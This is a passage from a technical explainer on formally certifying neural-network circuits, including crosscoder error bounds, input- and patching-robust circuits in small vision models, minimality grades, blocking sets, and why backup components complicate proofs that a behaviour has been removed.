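The accuracy bounds for Max-of-4 and for rearrangements both cover networks with a single layer. Each proof also took researchers considerable work by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to automate the process with a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activations in all of a model's layers with one shared set of features. The proof treats the crosscoder's description as the explained part and bounds its error layer by layer:

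εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + ηₗ

Here εₗ is the error after layer l, Kₗ is the most the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and ηₗ is the new error the layer adds. If every K is 2 and every η is 0.1, the error limits after the first four layers are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5. In a deep model, small errors can therefore grow larger than the margin.

Part of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron. The proof keeps the strongest feature at each neuron and treats the others as error. In TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30% of the total. Training the crosscoder to reduce these interactions raised that share to 80%, while the crosscoder's reconstruction error rose by 20%. The method gives informative bounds within a single MLP layer, but not for the whole model.

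Other work has included more realistic components or proved narrower claims. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) presents an algorithm that can prove that a given string fixes a model's output whatever text, up to a set length, follows it. They tested it on a one-layer transformer with attention, LayerNorm and an MLP. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies properties of attention, such as which positions receive the most attention, for every input within a bounded distance of a chosen one. Such a certificate covers far fewer inputs than a bound on overall accuracy.

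In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe informative bounds for much larger models as an open problem. Gross told Filan that he had found no fundamental obstacle, but GPT-2 small has more than 10,000 times as many parameters as the Max-of-4 model. A proof of this kind would still be sound despite GPT-2 small's backups and overlapping circuits, but it would be longer if the program examined them together, or its bound would be looser if the program assumed the worst about each one. With current methods, the bound could easily fall to zero.

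## Certifying a circuit and certifying its removal

A developer may want a guarantee about the circuit as well as the whole model. Hadad and colleagues have produced such guarantees for small vision networks, each proving that a circuit matches its model throughout a region of inputs. These guarantees establish that the circuit is sufficient, but proving a claim about removing the circuit requires a different certificate.

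### Two ways to certify a circuit

Write M(x) for the model's output on an input x, and C(x; a) for the circuit's output when the complement has the fixed values a. Hadad and colleagues define two properties, each with a tolerance δ:

- A circuit is input-robust if |C(z; a) − M(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in a region Z around some chosen inputs. The values a stay the same throughout, for example all zeros.
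- A circuit is patching-robust if |C(x; a) − M(x)| ≤ δ for each chosen input x and for all values a that the complement takes when the intact model runs on some input in Z.

Verifiers normally check one network at a time, but both properties compare two. The researchers therefore join the model and the circuit into one larger network, which they call a siamese encoding. For input robustness, it works as follows:

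1. Place a copy of the circuit beside the full model and feed both the same input.
2. Fix the copy's non-circuit components at a.
3. Ask the verifier whether any input in Z makes the two outputs differ by more than δ.

If the verifier proves that no such input exists, the circuit is input-robust. For patching robustness, the two halves receive different inputs. The full model runs on any z in Z and passes its non-circuit activations to the circuit, which runs on x. A three-branch version checks both properties at once.

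### Experiments on small vision networks

Hadad and colleagues found circuits with a greedy search. They started with the whole network, went through the components once from the last layer to the first, and removed a component if the remaining circuit still passed a test. They ran the search with each of two tests of input robustness, one that checked only sampled images and one that used the verifier. The table shows averages over at least 100 circuits per network. "Robust" means the circuit stayed within the tolerance throughout the region.

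| Task | Robust: sampled, certified | Time: sampled, certified | Components: sampled, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2%, 100% | 0.31 s, 612 s | 12.6, 15.8 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5%, 100% | 0.23 s, 2,971 s | 16.5, 19.2 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6%, 100% | 0.11 s, 991 s | 28.9, 29.6 |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 9.5%, 100% | 0.01 s, 180 s | 5.8, 6.8 |

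The 100% follows from the method, because the search removes a component only when the removal passes verification. The more informative result is that most sampled circuits failed, even though the certified circuits were only a few components larger. On MNIST, certification added about three neurons and took about 2,000 times as long.

The failure rate depends on the test and on the size of the region. When the MNIST circuits only had to preserve half of the winning digit's lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits were robust. The main MNIST experiment let each pixel change by up to 0.01. With changes of up to 0.05, none of the sampled circuits were robust, and the certified circuits kept an average of 28.8 of the network's 34 neurons (counting its ten outputs). A certificate for a large region may therefore apply to a circuit that is nearly the whole network.

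The patching results were similar. Of the MNIST circuits found with zero patching, 58.0% were patching-robust, compared with 55.7% for mean patching and 100% for the certified search. On the other three networks, the rates for zero and mean patching were between 33% and 63%. These figures exclude circuits on which the verifier timed out, which happened in 31% of cases on CIFAR-10.

The patching values came only from slightly altered versions of the same image, so the complement still carried most of the information about that image. In a later experiment, a circuit with no components passed because the patched values alone kept the output within the tolerance. The researchers excluded this circuit from their results. Patching with values from images of other digits would test sufficiency much more strictly.

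Hadad and colleagues did not test a language model. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) attributes the small scale of such work to the difficulty of extending verification to modern transformers. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used a similar paired network on single layers of GPT-2 and other language models to bound the difference between each layer and the interpretable network that researchers use to describe it. They had to construct a separate set of activations for each layer, because verifiers can't yet carry a set of inputs through the full model.

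### Four grades of minimality

A greedy search can leave unnecessary components in the circuit. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality and illustrate them with six components whose outputs combine by XOR (the result is 1 if an odd number of them are 1). The inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1. Component v₁ copies x₂, v₂ and v₃ both copy x₁, v₄ and v₅ both compute x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ is always 0. The two identical pairs cancel out, so the full network outputs x₂.

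| Grade | Requirement, besides being faithful | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks the circuit | {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | {v₁} |

The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} shows why testing single removals isn't enough. Removing either v₂ or v₃ alone changes the output, but removing both leaves v₁, which still gives the correct output.

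Stronger grades of minimality take more checks. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a binary search would find a quasi-minimal circuit in about eight checks, while repeating the greedy search until no more heads can be removed could take 10,440 checks to reach local minimality. Even the strongest grade doesn't make a circuit unique. In the toy model, where b supplies whatever p fails to supply, {p} and {b} are both cardinally minimal under zero patching.

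### When a larger circuit is less faithful

A faithfulness test is monotonic if adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. With a monotonic test, one greedy pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit, because if removing a component makes the circuit fail at some stage, every subset of that circuit without the component fails too.

Ordinary tests often aren't monotonic. In the XOR example, {v₁} is faithful but {v₁, v₂} isn't, because v₂ adds a copy of x₁ that nothing cancels. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván found that, under the criteria Wang and colleagues used for the indirect-object circuit, removing components can similarly make an incomplete circuit complete.

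Hadad and colleagues present a proof that requiring both input and patching robustness gives a monotonic test under two conditions:

1. The region that supplies the patching values contains the region of inputs.
2. Any values that different components take on different inputs also occur together on a single input in the patching region.

The second condition is very demanding. In an ordinary layered network, the first hidden layer determines the second, so the two layers' values can occur in every combination only if the second layer is constant within the region.

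The proof also treats the circuit's own components as if they kept their intact values while the complement is patched. A backup component inside the circuit doesn't. Take two independent inputs, s₁ and s₂, and let

q = s₁

p = s₂

b = max(0, s₂ − p)

y = q + b

In the intact model, b is always 0 and y equals s₁. The circuit {q} passes because patching b with its value from any other input still gives 0. The circuit {q, b} fails because when s₂ is 1 and the patch sets p to 0, b rises to 1 and the output becomes s₁ + 1. Adding the backup b therefore breaks a faithful circuit, even though the example meets both conditions. Researchers can't rely on the minimality guarantee when components in the circuit respond to patched components.

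### Blocking sets

A blocking set is a set of components that includes at least one component from every faithful circuit, so a circuit that contains none of them cannot be faithful. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) defines a "vital set" of neurons in the same way.

With a monotonic test, a set is a blocking set exactly when removing it from the full model breaks faithfulness. Hadad and colleagues prove a duality for this case:

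- The smallest set that shares a component with every blocking set is a smallest faithful circuit.
- The smallest set that shares a component with every faithful circuit is a smallest blocking set.

The smallest faithful circuit and the smallest blocking set can differ in size. In the earlier example, any five of ten equal components gave the right answer, so the smallest faithful circuits have five components, but blocking the answer requires removing at least six.

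The duality also gives a way to search for the smallest circuit. The researchers remove each component on its own, then every pair and triple, and record which removals break faithfulness. They then compute the smallest set that overlaps with all of these removals. If this set is faithful, it is a smallest circuit. If not, its size is still a lower bound for every faithful circuit. On 50 MNIST images, no circuit from the greedy search was smaller than this bound, and some matched it. Testing the removals took a lot of computation, since 34 neurons have 6,579 subsets of up to three.

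### Certificates for the toy model

In the toy model, the choice of patching values changes both the certified circuits and the blocking sets. The tolerance is zero, and the inputs are s = 0 and s = 1.

| | Zero patching | Patching with values reached in the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| {p} | Faithful | Faithful |
| {b} | Faithful | Fails at s = 0 when p is patched to 1 |
| {p, b} | Faithful | Faithful |
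| Empty circuit | Fails at s = 1 | Fails when p comes from the other input |
| Smallest blocking set | {p, b} | {p} |

Under zero patching, {p} and {b} are separate faithful circuits, so a blocking set must contain both. This matches the earlier removal results.

The second column uses the kind of values that patching robustness requires. The backup b is 0 on every input to the intact model, so the test of {p} always patches b to 0. The certificate for {p} is correct, but it doesn't cover removing p, because the test never measures what b would do if p failed.

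{p} is also a blocking set here, even though setting p to zero changes no output. This is because {b} fails only when p is patched to 1 at s = 0, which produces the behaviour on an input that doesn't call for it. That failure is not evidence that disabling p removes the behaviour when s = 1.

### Why a blocking set doesn't prove removal

A circuit is unfaithful if its output differs too much from the model's on even one input, whereas a claim that a behaviour has been removed requires it to be absent on every stated input.

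Suppose a model has a margin of 4 on each of 1,000 prompts, and the tolerance is 2. Disabling a set B lowers the margin to 1.5 on one prompt and changes nothing on the others. Under a monotonic test, B is a blocking set because the change of 2.5 exceeds the tolerance. But the model still answers all 1,000 prompts correctly, so the removal claim is false on every prompt.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, gives an example from a language model the size of GPT-2 small, modified to make verification easier. The model had to close a quotation with the right mark, single or double, on 1,280 prompts. Two heads appeared to be responsible, but with both set to zero, the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of them.

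Somani replaced the attention patterns of these heads with short programs and then adjusted only the replaced heads. The resulting certified circuit has three connections and uses one of the two heads. It gives the right answer on all 1,280 prompts. Each connection is necessary, meaning that deleting it changes the circuit's answer on at least one prompt, and deleting any one of them changes 640 answers.

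However, that necessity applies only when the circuit runs alone. With both replaced heads disabled, the full model still answers 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts (98.1%) correctly, so a backup exists alongside the certified circuit. Further training can strengthen such a backup. In an earlier version, Somani trained the whole model around the programs, and it no longer depended on them for any of the prompts. Somani prevented this in the final version by freezing the rest of the model.

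### What a removal certificate must prove

Let B be the set of components to disable, V the set of replacement values that count as disabling it, and X the set of inputs that the claim covers. If the behaviour is choosing a particular answer, a removal certificate must prove that

margin(x; B = v) < 0 for every x in X and every v in V

Every component outside B must recompute, in order:

cᵢ = fᵢ(x, v, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

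Here c₁ to cᵢ₋₁ are the new values of the earlier components outside B, so the proof uses the value a backup takes after the removal. Suppose the other components contribute −1.0 to the margin once B is off, and a backup contributes between 0 and 0.2 in the intact model but up to 1.4 after the removal. With the intact range, the margin is at most −0.8 and the removal seems proven. With the correct range, the margin could be as high as 0.4, and the proof fails.

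If "disable" means deleting the components, V contains a single value. The verifier then only has to check one edited network for an input where the margin is zero or higher, and it doesn't need a paired encoding. If the claim covers any way of disabling B, V has to include every allowed replacement.

The definition of "absent" also needs care when there are only two possible answers. With the whole original circuit disabled, Somani's model still chose correctly on 710 of the 1,280 prompts, but a model that had lost the ability and always chose a double quotation mark would be right on 640. Requiring a wrong answer on every prompt would therefore be too strict. A better requirement is that the model's preference for double over single marks changes by at most ε when only the opening mark changes. Checking this does need a paired encoding, because it compares two runs of the edited model.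 For a behaviour such as giving instructions for a weapon, though, requiring absence on every input is appropriate.

Even one such check can take a lot of computation. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) lists several properties that must hold on every input as co-NP-complete, so no known method checks them efficiently in all cases. One counterexample refutes a removal claim, so it makes sense to test the claim on sample inputs before trying to prove it.

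### Contracts that allow for backups

There are three ways to write an assume-guarantee contract for a model with backups.

The simplest option is to restrict the contract to the intact state, as in the toy model's assumption that b = 0 while p = s. Nobody then has to work out how the backups respond to damage. But the contract then can't support a removal claim, and any edit, compression or further training that changes the circuit requires a new proof.

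Another option is to include the backups in the module. In the toy model, the module would then be {p, b}. This supports a removal claim, but the developer has to find every backup that matters, and removing the larger module may damage other behaviours that use the same components. The module can also become too large to explain anything. When Somani searched for a circuit that chooses the right closing bracket, the only one that was correct on all 512 new test prompts kept all 144 heads.

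The developer can also list alternative circuits and guarantee that the behaviour continues as long as at least one of them is undamaged. For the toy model, the list is {p} and {b}. Such a guarantee is useful for showing that a desirable behaviour is resilient, although the proof must also show that the damaged components can't interfere with the surviving circuit. Each circuit on the list needs its own certificate, and there can be thousands of circuits. An incomplete list can support a claim of resilience but not a claim of removal, because an unlisted circuit might still produce the behaviour.

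### The cost of searching every subset

In principle, a developer could find all the backups and alternative circuits by testing every subset of components. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analysed how hard such searches are for multi-layer perceptrons, with single neurons as the components. The table gives some of its results.

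| Problem | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of at most *k* neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find at most *k* neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a blocking set of at most *k* neurons | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Check that the output survives the loss of any *k* neurons from a given set | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
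| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | Polynomial time | Open |

An algorithm can easily check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known algorithm finds one efficiently in every case. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out a counterexample among all possible inputs. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that finding a small sufficient circuit stays hard in shallow networks and that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a good approximation. These are worst-case results, so a particular trained network could be easier to search. Transformers contain multi-layer perceptrons, so the results also apply to searches for circuits of neurons within them.

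The results help explain why common search methods return circuits with unnecessary components. A fast greedy search is well suited to finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which is guaranteed to contain at least one component whose removal breaks it, but the others may be unnecessary.

The fourth problem in the table tests directly for backups. With *s* = 1, the toy model's set {p, b} passes for *k* = 1 but fails for *k* = 2. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this check becomes manageable for a single input if the given set is small. Their result for all inputs also requires a small number of input neurons. The same approach would work for a short list of attention heads, such as the three name-movers and eight backups in GPT-2 small. These eleven heads have 2,048 subsets, which a researcher could test on each prompt. But this test can't detect a backup outside the list.
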